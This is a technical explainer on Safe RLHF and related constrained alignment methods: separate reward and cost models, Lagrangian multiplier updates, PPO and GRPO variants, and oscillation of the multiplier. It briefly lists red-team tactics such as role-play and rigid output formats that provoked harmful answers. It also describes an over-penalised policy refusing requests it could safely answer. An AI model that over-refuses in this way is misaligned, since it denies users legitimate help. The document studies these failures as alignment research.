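# Constrained preference optimization with separate reward and cost models

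## The problem: maximise reward while keeping cost within a budget

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for turning a language model trained on raw text into an assistant. Annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. This single score has to reflect everything the annotators cared about. In a chat assistant, helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, because the most helpful reply to a dangerous request may also be the most harmful one.

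Constrained preference optimization scores each response with two separate models. The reward model, r(x, y), scores how helpful a response y is to a prompt x. The cost model, c(x, y), scores how harmful the response is, with values above zero meaning harmful. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost at or below a chosen limit, the cost budget b. The idea comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents that maximise reward under limits on cost. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as the first to bring this idea into RLHF.

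The policy, π(y | x), is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, which has usually already had supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and safety with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is safer because it refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is more helpful because it gives a full, well-organised answer. An annotator who must give a single overall ranking has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and different annotators will make different choices.

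Safe RLHF collects separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so crowdworkers don't have to weigh one against the other. They first check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and mark the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This produces two sets of comparisons over the same responses, plus a safe or unsafe label for each response.

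To test whether separating helpfulness from safety improved the labels, Dai and colleagues also collected single overall rankings for the responses of their first training round. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on the single ranking. In spot checks of a tenth of the data, researchers approved at least 90% of the annotators' work with separate labels and less than 80% with the single ranking. Random choices would agree on half of all pairs, so a gain of five to seven points is larger than it looks, although a great deal of disagreement remains.

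The public datasets make the gain look less dependable. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) released *BeaverTails*, which contains safety labels for 333,963 question-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two criteria, collected under the same two-stage scheme. Their annotators agreed on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the level that Dai and colleagues found for the single ranking. The two studies used different prompts and responses, so the figures are not directly comparable. The BeaverTails annotators agreed more often, 81.68% of the time, on whether a response was safe. People seem to find it much easier to judge whether an answer is harmful than which of two answers is more harmful, and the cost model uses both kinds of judgement.

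A later dataset from the same group allows a closer comparison. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, with a mixture of human and AI annotation. They also collected 166,800 preference comparisons, in which the same response pairs carry both separate rankings and a single overall one. They then trained three small Llama-based models on each kind of label and counted how often the trained model beat its own starting point:

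| Starting model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained on separate labels did better in every comparison, but they were also trained with Safe RLHF, while the single-label models were trained with ordinary RLHF. The BeaverTails ablation has the same weakness. The model trained with separate labels and a constraint beat Alpaca-7B on 85.57% of prompts for helpfulness and 82.57% for harmlessness, compared with 65.07% and 68.64% for a model trained on mixed labels with a fixed weighting. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the labels. A simpler and better argument for separate labels is that a budget on harm requires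 a measure of harm, which a single overall ranking does not provide.

### Two models, and where zero lies

Both models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A difference of 1 gives a preference probability of about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. If y_w is the response the annotator chose as more helpful and y_l the other, the reward model minimises the negative log-likelihood of the choices:

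L_R = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ].

This loss does not determine the scores uniquely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that two score functions imply the same preference probabilities if they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt. For example, costs of −2 and 1 for two responses fit the comparisons as well as costs of 3 and 6. This does not harm the reward model, since adding a constant to every response's reward does not change which policy is best. But a cost model with this ambiguity cannot be used to enforce a budget. A budget of zero would permit some mixtures of the two responses under the first pair of costs and none under the second, although the annotators' rankings are identical in the two cases.

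Dai and colleagues therefore add the safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's loss. In the harmlessness data y_w denotes the *more harmful* response, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless:

L_C = −E[ log σ( c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l) ) ] − E[ log σ( s_w · c(x, y_w) ) + log σ( s_l · c(x, y_l) ) ].

The added classification part is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry comparison with a hypothetical response y₀ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. A harmful response should rank as more harmful than y₀, with probability σ(c(x, y) − 0) = σ(c(x, y)), and a harmless one should rank as less harmful, with probability σ(−c(x, y)). No actual y₀ is needed, because the label already records which side of the boundary each response is on. The classification part fixes the zero point because adding 5 to every cost for a prompt would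 leave the ranking part of the loss unchanged, but harmless responses would now have positive costs and the classification part would rise. The cost can also be read roughly as a probability. A cost of 3 corresponds to an estimated probability of about 95% that the response is labelled harmful, and a cost of −2 to about 12%.

The two parts of the loss could conflict if an annotator ranked a safe response as more harmful than an unsafe one. The BeaverTails guidelines rule this out by requiring annotators to rank safe responses above unsafe ones for harmlessness.

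Rankings supply degrees of harm that yes-or-no safety labels lack, so they are useful even though the labels are more reliable. Ji and colleagues tried replacing the ranking-based BeaverTails cost model with 14 binary classifiers, one for each category of harm. With the ranking-based cost model, the trained model beat Alpaca-7B on harmlessness for 82.57% of prompts. This fell to 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 probabilities, and to 59.07% when it was their mean. Ji and colleagues suggest that the mean does worse because the number of categories a response falls into is a poor guide to how harmful it is.

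In the first round of Safe RLHF, the cost model ordered 74.47% of test pairs correctly and put 95.62% of responses on the right side of zero. (The BeaverTails paper gives 74.37% for what appears to be the same model, so one of the two figures is probably an error.) The reward model ordered 78.13% of its pairs correctly. For a budget, the cost model's classification accuracy matters most, and it fell from 95.62% to 84.54% in the second round and was 85.88% in the third. A plausible cause of the drop is that, between the first and second rounds, the researchers began adding prompts designed to break the model's safety training. PKU-SafeRLHF provides some independent support for the zero point. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to grade the safety of responses and compared the grades with the cost scores. A score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, where the annotators' scale passes from unsafe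 to safe.

The budget can also be defined relative to the reference policy instead of as an absolute cost. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy by a chosen margin. Any prompt-dependent shift in the cost model adds the same amount to both policies' expected costs and cancels in the difference, so the margin is meaningful even if the cost model is learned from comparisons alone. However, the margin only sets how much safer the trained policy must be, so if the reference policy is very harmful, the trained policy may still be harmful after a large improvement.

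### The constrained problem

With the two models trained and frozen, the task is to find the policy that solves

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to: E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ b,

where the expectations run over prompts from the training set and responses drawn from π. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, state the problem in this form. The KL term is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as they separate. With strength β it charges the policy for leaving the region where the learned scores are accurate. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every individual response, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. Their notation has a constant d in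 place of the budget, with b = −d.

The standard tool for such a problem is the Lagrangian, which replaces the hard limit with a price. A multiplier λ ≥ 0 charges the policy for each unit of expected cost above the budget, and credits it for each unit below:

L(π, λ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · ( E[ c(x, y) ] − b ).

For any policy within the budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least as large as the original objective. The dual function, g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ), is therefore at least the best value of the constrained problem for every λ ≥ 0. Strong duality means that the minimum of g equals that best value. When it holds, the constrained search over language models becomes a search for one number, λ. At the right λ, either λ is zero because the best unconstrained policy is already within the budget, or the expected cost equals b.

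The claim holds here because expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities π(y | x), and the KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave. Liu and colleagues verify the concavity by showing that the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with negative entries −β / π(y | x). The claim also requires Slater's condition, that some policy has an expected cost *strictly* below the budget. Huang and colleagues assume this, and *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states the gap between that cost and the budget as an explicit positive number and adds that the optimal policy is unique. (Liu and colleagues print the condition with a sign that would allow a policy slightly over budget, presumably a misprint.) In practice, a model that refuses everything will usually meet the condition unless the budget is extreme.

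The proof assumes that every probability π(y | x) can vary independently, but a real language model sets them all through shared weights, and the objective is not concave in those weights. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) accordingly ties the concave structure to optimisation over all stochastic policies. For constrained reinforcement learning in general, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the result holds approximately when the parametrisation is rich enough. Large language models are about as rich as parametrisations get, so the duality gap is perhaps a minor worry. However, the theorem does not establish whether a given algorithm finds the optimum.

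### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

For any fixed λ the budget only adds the constant λb, and what remains is an ordinary KL-penalised problem with the combined reward r − λc. It has an exact solution:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( ( r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ) / β ) / Z_λ(x),

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this expression into the Lagrangian. For a single prompt, L becomes −β · KL(π ‖ π_λ) + β log Z_λ(x) + λb. Only the KL term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π = π_λ. This tilted policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted, upwards for reward and downwards for cost. A small β makes the reweighting sharper, and a large β keeps the policy near its starting point.

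The formula can't be used directly because Z_λ(x) sums over every text the model could write, which is far too many to compute. Training therefore has to approximate the tilted policy, usually by one of two methods.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general reinforcement learning method that alternates between sampling from the current policy and making several passes of gradient updates on the samples. Each sampled action has an estimated advantage A, which is how much better it did than expected. Let ρ be the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ). This removes any gain from moving ρ further than ε from 1 in the direction that increases ρA, which discourages destructively large steps. On seven simulated robotics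 tasks, the average normalised score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit. In RLHF the actions are tokens, the score model's score is applied at the last token, and each token also receives its share of the KL penalty. PPO takes a lot of compute because it needs fresh text from the policy throughout training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues take the tilted policy for λ = 0 and solve it for the reward: r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). Substituted into the Bradley-Terry formula, the intractable Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. What is left is a supervised loss on the policy itself:

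L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ].

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The loss uses only one preference order and has no expected-cost term, so it cannot directly enforce a budget. Training DPO on harmlessness rankings would not help much either, because the prompt-dependent constant Z(x) cancels out of the loss, leaving the policy's implied costs without a zero point.

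### A worked example

A case with three possible responses is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that a single prompt asks for something risky, and let β = 1. The policy can refuse, give cautious help, or comply harmfully:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | Cost c | Reference probability × e^r | Optimal probability at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.4 | 0 | −2 | 0.40 | 3% |
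| Cautious help | 0.4 | 2 | −1 | 2.96 | 21% |
| Harmful compliance | 0.2 | 4 | +3 | 10.92 | 76% |

The reference policy has an expected reward of 1.6 and an expected cost of −0.6, so it already satisfies a budget of zero. Setting λ = 0 means training on the reward alone. The reweighted values add up to Z = 14.28, and dividing them by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises to 3.47, but expected cost rises to 2.03, far over the budget.

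Always refusing has a cost of −2, so any budget above −2 meets Slater's condition. At exactly −2 the condition fails because the only policy within budget always refuses. No finite multiplier λ can produce that policy, since the tilted policy gives every response some probability. A budget of zero is well above −2, and a positive λ will bring the policy's expected cost down to it. At λ = 0, harmful compliance is 3.7 times as likely as cautious help. Their costs differ by 4, so each increase of 0.1 in λ multiplies that ratio by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67.

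## Primal-dual PPO: training the policy and the multiplier together

In the three-response example, the tilted policy's expected cost reaches zero at λ ≈ 0.51. At that value the policy refuses 13% of the time, gives cautious help 59% of the time and complies harmfully 28% of the time, for an expected reward of 2.30. Finding λ in this example takes a sum over three responses, but a language model has too many possible responses to sum over. Safe RLHF therefore estimates the expected cost from samples and alternates between updating the policy and updating λ during training. In optimisation theory, the policy's problem is called the primal and the multiplier's problem the dual, hence the name primal-dual PPO. Much of the literature calls the method PPO-Lagrangian.

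### One update of the policy

At each update in the runs of Dai and colleagues, the policy wrote two responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, which makes sampling more varied than the model's own probabilities would. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished response. Dai and colleagues divide each token's share of the KL penalty equally between the two signals:

r̂_t = r_t − (β/2) · log( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

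ĉ_t = c_t + (β/2) · log( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

Here r_t and c_t are zero except at the last token, and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The reason for the split becomes clear when training recombines the two signals, with a division by 1 + λ:

(r̂_t − λĉ_t) / (1 + λ) = (r_t − λc_t) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) )

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update steady, because the weights on reward and cost, 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), always add up to one. At λ = 9, for example, cost has 90% of the weight. Without the division, a rise in λ would act like a sudden rise in the learning rate. Splitting the KL penalty between reward and cost keeps its strength at β/2 whatever λ is. If the whole penalty had stayed with the reward, the division would have shrunk it to β/(1 + λ), making it weakest when λ was highest.

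As a side effect, the KL penalty has strength (1 + λ)β/2 relative to the undivided score r − λc, which equals β only at λ = 1. A higher multiplier therefore also keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, so Safe RLHF solves a slightly different problem from the one with a constant β.

Two more networks, the critics, use the text so far to predict the total reward and cost of a response. Comparing these predictions with what follows gives each token an advantage for reward, A_r, and an advantage for cost, A_c. Training can then make a harmful sentence in the middle of a response less likely without treating the rest of the response the same way. A single critic for r − λc would save memory, but its target would change whenever λ changed, while separate critics would remain valid. A public copy of the launch script from PKU-Alignment, the group that released the Safe RLHF code, initializes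 each critic from the corresponding reward or cost model.

The PPO step then limits how far each token's probability ratio ρ can move, with ε = 0.1 in all the published runs. Dai and colleagues' equations apply the limit to the reward and cost advantages separately, then combine the results. Taken literally, this is wrong for the cost, because PPO's minimum is designed for a quantity that training tries to raise, and training tries to lower cost. For a token that makes a response more harmful, the printed formula keeps pushing the probability down no matter how far ρ has fallen. It also stops pushing once ρ rises above 1 + ε, when the token most needs correction.

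Combining the advantages first avoids the problem:

A = ( A_r − λA_c ) / (1 + λ),

followed by a single clipped step on A. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses this order. The Safe RLHF training code probably does too, since the printed version would leave the cost half of the update without PPO's protection against large steps. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should combine before clipping.

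Each update also includes a supervised loss on instruction-following examples, with weight γ. Such a term is usually meant to keep the policy from losing general ability while it is trained on the reward and cost scores.

### Updating the multiplier

After the policy has moved, the multiplier changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where J_C is the estimated expected cost minus the budget, and α is a learning rate. If responses cost more than the budget allows, λ rises and the next policy updates weigh harm more heavily. If they cost less, λ falls. In the three-response example the tilted policy for λ = 1 has an expected cost of −1.07, so with a budget of zero and α = 0.01 the rule lowers λ by about 1%, to 0.989.

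The rule comes from gradient ascent on the penalty λ · J_C with ln λ as the variable, which keeps λ positive. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the more common rule, which adds a multiple of J_C to λ itself and resets any negative result to zero. That rule can turn the penalty off, while the logarithmic rule can only make it very small.

The logarithm also makes the speed of adjustment depend on λ. The relative change is proportional to λ, so the absolute change is roughly proportional to λ². A multiplier that has drifted down to 0.1 responds about a hundred times more slowly than one at 1. High multipliers have the opposite problem. With α = 0.04 and the average cost stuck at 1 above the budget, λ would double from 1 to 2 in 13 updates, pass 5 on the 21st and pass 100 on the 27th. A working system presumably needs some limit on this, and the copy of the launch script sets a maximum of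 5. (Its KL coefficient is 0.01, where the published runs used 0.1, so its other settings may differ from the published ones too.)

Dai and colleagues estimate J_C from a moving average of the cost model's outputs, because a single batch contains few responses and a handful of unusually dangerous prompts could otherwise change the multiplier sharply. The launch script averages over 128 responses. The estimate excludes the share of the KL penalty used to train the cost critic, so the budget applies only to harm.

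*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows that the slope of the dual function at any λ is the budget minus the tilted policy's expected cost. So if the trained policy stays close to the tilted policy for the current λ, the Safe RLHF update moves λ downhill on the dual function, towards the right multiplier. But the policy takes only small steps between changes of λ, so the measured cost comes from a policy that has not yet adjusted to the current λ. This lag is one reason λ can oscillate.

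In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) note that earlier Safe RLHF methods had only empirical support, and prove global convergence for two related primal-dual methods. Their methods learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model and treat a conversation as a process with no fixed end, so the guarantee does not directly apply to PPO with learned reward and cost models.

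### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. They called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran primal-dual PPO. They also changed the reference policy, using Beaver-v1 in the second round, so the KL penalty limited how far the policy could drift within a round but not over all three.

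| Setting | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | Beaver-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budget b | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Initial λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate α for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight γ on the supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A budget of zero only requires the average cost to be no higher than the boundary between safe and unsafe. Safe responses offset harmful ones in this average, so a policy can meet the budget and still give many harmful answers, as in the small example, where 28% were harmful. A cost of −3 corresponds to an estimated probability of about 5% that a response is harmful, so the later budget is far stricter. The fourfold increase in α also lets λ react faster.

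Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had human judges compare the models in pairs and fitted Elo ratings to the results. Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31. Dai and colleagues call the two sets of evaluations almost consistent. Both favour Beaver-v3 on both measures, but the larger gain was in helpfulness with human judges and in harmlessness with GPT-4.

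These are large improvements over a weak baseline. Alpaca-7B had learned to do little besides follow instructions, and about half of its responses fell on the unsafe side of the safety boundary. The researchers also built the evaluation set themselves, combining prompts written for the 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers.

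Red-teaming before the second and third rounds makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from the constrained optimisation. The researchers attacked the latest model by hand and added the successful prompts to the training set. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, for example, Beaver-v1 refused but discussed the merits of knives and guns in the same response. Other successful attacks had the model play a role, argue for the advantages of something harmful, or follow a rigid output format. Beaver-v3 was trained on new labels for such prompts. Ordinary RLHF on the same data would also have improved the model, but there is no three-round RLHF run for comparison.

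Dai and colleagues made a one-round comparison, before any red-teaming, by training another model with ordinary PPO on the first round's single overall rankings. Its helpfulness rose clearly, but its harmlessness rose much less than under Safe RLHF. New prompts can't explain this difference, but the labels, the number of scoring models and the optimisation method all differed between the two runs.

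### Does adapting the multiplier help?

A narrower comparison keeps both scoring models and removes only the multiplier update, so the policy trains on r − νc with a constant ν. Dai and colleagues tried ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, and 5 or more improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than Safe RLHF.

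In theory the gap shouldn't exist. The best policy for a given multiplier is the tilted policy, whose formula depends on the value of λ but not on how training reached it. In the three-response example, a run with ν = 0.51 from the first step has the same optimum as a run whose multiplier ends up at 0.51. The sweep may have missed the right value, since 0.5, 1 and 2 are far apart. But if Safe RLHF beat the fixed weights on both criteria, the coarse sweep explains only part of the gap. Each tilted policy already has the best reward, net of the KL penalty, for its level of cost, so an adaptive method can at best match the curve of fixed-weight optima.

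The KL penalty may partly explain the poor results at the highest fixed weights. The formula for fixed weighting has no division by 1 + ν, so the penalty keeps its strength β while the combined score grows with ν. Relative to r − λc, the penalty in Safe RLHF is 5.5 times as strong as under fixed weighting with the same weight at λ = 10, and about 50 times as strong at λ = 100. If Dai and colleagues ran the fixed weights exactly as written, the highest ones let the policy move much further from the reference policy.

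Training also stops long before the optimum, so the result depends on the path it takes. An adaptive multiplier can penalise harm heavily while the model is still unsafe and ease off once it is within budget, whereas a constant weight applies the same pressure throughout. In addition, the theory describes expected reward and cost, while the evaluation uses win rates against Alpaca-7B as judged by GPT-4. A method could do better on one measure without doing better on the other.

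A cleaner test would fix ν at the value where λ settles and repeat the run with the same normalisation and KL penalty. If the fixed run did as well, adaptation would help only by finding the weight. That would still be useful, because each fixed weight in a sweep requires a full training run, and a weight that suits one pair of scoring models may not suit the next pair, whose scores can have a different spread. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), by contrast, replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

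Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the cost model with the logits of a safety classifier, which are its raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Harmlessness improved much less, consistent with the BeaverTails experiment on binary classifiers.

### Safe RLHF-V: images as well as text

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, applied the method to models that answer questions about images. Training was much less stable than with text alone, and plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They therefore used the linear update and kept λ within a fixed range:

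λ_new = the value of λ + α · J_C, moved to the nearest point between 0 and λ_max.

The paper calls the ceiling λ_max the "budget bound", although it limits the multiplier, not the cost. In this setting, the cost model, which scores harm, needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model reached 82.2% accuracy, while the cost model reached 54.5%, barely better than guessing. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4%.

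Safe RLHF-V trained three models of about seven billion parameters and used GPT-4o to compare each with its own starting point on five benchmarks. The trained models won more than half the comparisons for both safety and helpfulness in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, though the gains varied a good deal. On the BeaverTails-V test set, the LLaVA-1.5 model won 57.9% of safety comparisons and 77.0% of helpfulness comparisons, while a version trained with PPO on safety alone won 95.7% for safety. The paper's headline improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to the 50% that a model would score against itself, since the LLaVA-1.6 model won about 67% of comparisons on each criterion, averaged over the five benchmarks.

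Ji and colleagues also varied the starting value of λ on the Qwen2-VL-7B model, and this experiment is better evidence for adaptation than the fixed-weight sweep. When they kept λ fixed, results depended heavily on the value chosen, and at the extremes the model produced gibberish. When they let λ adapt, win rates for helpfulness and safety stayed near 70% for every starting value. An adaptive multiplier is evidently less sensitive to a poor starting value, although someone still has to choose the ceiling.

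In their training curve, λ rises quickly to its ceiling, stays there while the cost falls, oscillates for a time and then declines to zero. This decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that training searches for one correct multiplier. If the correct value were zero, training on the reward alone would have met the cost budget from the start. More likely, the heavy early penalty moved the policy to a region where increasing reward no longer caused much harm, and training ended before that could change. In that case, the benefit came from penalizing cost heavily first and favoring reward later, which no single fixed weight could reproduce.

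### Replacing PPO with group-relative methods

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that needs no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Using GRPO in Safe RLHF would remove two networks, the reward critic and the cost critic. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows how to add constraints to GRPO and finds that the obvious method causes problems.

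The obvious method is to combine reward and cost into one score using the current multiplier λ, then standardise that score within the group. This makes the effective weights depend on λ through the score's standard deviation. Suppose reward and cost vary independently within a group, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and both have a nominal weight of 0.5. The combined score then has a standard deviation of about 1.58, and the effective weights on standardised reward and cost are 0.32 and 0.95, so cost counts three times as much as reward. With several constraints, raising one multiplier also changes the effective weights on all the others.

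Girgis and colleagues reverse the order, standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining the resulting advantages, so that the multipliers are the effective weights. They also make the weights on reward and constraints add up to one, for much the same reason that Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ.

The remedy changes the objective, as they acknowledge. In the original Lagrangian, the multiplier weights a unit of cost, but here it weights a standard deviation of cost within one group. If a prompt's responses are all nearly harmless, standardisation makes the trivial differences between them as large as those for a prompt with one dangerous response. The multiplier update still uses the unstandardised cost, so the policy meets the budget if λ settles at a positive value, but it may not be the policy with the highest reward within that budget.

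The experiments favour the reversed order all the same. In a small gridworld, where an agent had to reach a goal while touching lava and running its battery low in at most 1% of cases, the reversed order gave steadier results over five random seeds and used the allowance. The obvious order forced both rates almost to zero, even though its multipliers were small. Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in the right format. The table shows the share of correct answers:

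| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combined before standardising | GRPO, standardised before combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

GRPO's advantage over PPO-Lagrangian is large for the small models and disappears for the largest. At 3 billion parameters the PPO-Lagrangian model wrote answers of 753 tokens on average, more than twice as long as either GRPO version, so that run may just have gone badly. On a driving benchmark, constrained GRPO scored higher than PPO-Lagrangian on real scenes (0.774 against 0.737) but lower on synthetic ones (0.516 against 0.536). Both did better than the best unconstrained GRPO run with fixed weights, which scored 0.623 on real scenes and 0.385 on synthetic ones. But constrained GRPO kept the car within the drivable area in only 92.8% of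 the real test scenes, below the training target of 99%.

Other groups have adopted the same order of operations. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses it for models that control robots from images and instructions. It relies on clipping to keep each step small and drops the KL penalty, so the formula for the tilted policy no longer applies. *AP-GRPO* (2026), which reconstructs the speech of people with speech disorders, standardises its reward and constraint separately. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a constrained form of GRPO from game theory, in which the multiplier rises when a cost exceeds its limit.

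*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) trains clinical agents with constrained GRPO, and one of its constraints limits how often an agent fails to escalate a case that it should have. These errors are so serious that the safety multiplier λ would otherwise grow until it destabilised training, so the researchers cap it at 6. Once λ reaches the cap, the policy can exceed the budget without any further increase in the penalty. The researchers accept that the cap removes any guarantee and report the safety levels that the agents reached.

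*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the chat assistant with learned scores for helpfulness and harm, a setting in which Girgis and colleagues did not test constrained GRPO. It uses the Safe RLHF project's released reward and cost models, and trains the policy and multiplier in alternation by a plain policy gradient. Its policy, Pythia-70m, has one hundredth as many parameters as Alpaca-7B.

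## Why the multiplier oscillates and how to damp it

The lag between the policy and the multiplier in primal-dual PPO can start a cycle. λ rises for as long as the cost of the responses exceeds the budget, so it peaks when the cost returns to the budget. λ is then well above the correct value, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious and refuses requests that it could safely answer. The cost is now below the budget, and λ falls. The reward gradually pulls the policy back towards harmful answers, and λ is at its lowest when the cost reaches the budget again.

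In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recorded this pattern while training simulated robots under a cost limit. In one task, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. That gap is typical of a multiplier that adds up past excess cost, because a running total peaks when the quantity being added goes from positive to negative.

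### The cycle in a game with two numbers

The smallest model of this process is a game in which one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. (Here x and y are plain numbers, not a prompt and a response.) The solution is x = y = 0. Think of x as the expected cost above the budget and y as the amount by which λ exceeds its correct value. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

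x_new = x − ηy and y_new = y + ηx.

A high multiplier lowers the cost, and an excess cost raises the multiplier. Squaring and adding the two equations gives x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), so a smaller step size η slows the outward spiral but never reverses it. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step. The pair (x, y) circles the solution about once every 63 steps and ends each turn 37% further out.

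The outward drift disappears if the multiplier is updated using the new x instead of the old one, and the pair then circles at a constant size. Safe RLHF updates the policy before λ, so this version of the game matches it more closely, although delays in measuring the cost can bring the drift back.

### Average convergence and last-iterate convergence

The averages of x and y over training can still converge to the solution while the current pair gets no closer, which is called average-iterate convergence. Last-iterate convergence means the current pair itself approaches the solution. Summing the updates of x over K steps shows that the average of y equals (x_0 − x_K) / (ηK). If x stays within fixed limits, this average shrinks towards zero as K grows, and the same holds for the average of x.

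The standard guarantee for gradient methods applies only to the average of the iterates, and it requires bounded variables or shrinking step sizes. With simultaneous updates, a fixed step size and no bounds, the iterate x_K grows exponentially and eventually makes the average diverge too.

Developers deploy the last policy, or at least a single one. Using the average policy would mean storing every intermediate model and choosing one at random for each conversation, so some users would get the over-cautious model and others the harmful one. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReLOAD* that averaging the networks' weights is no substitute.

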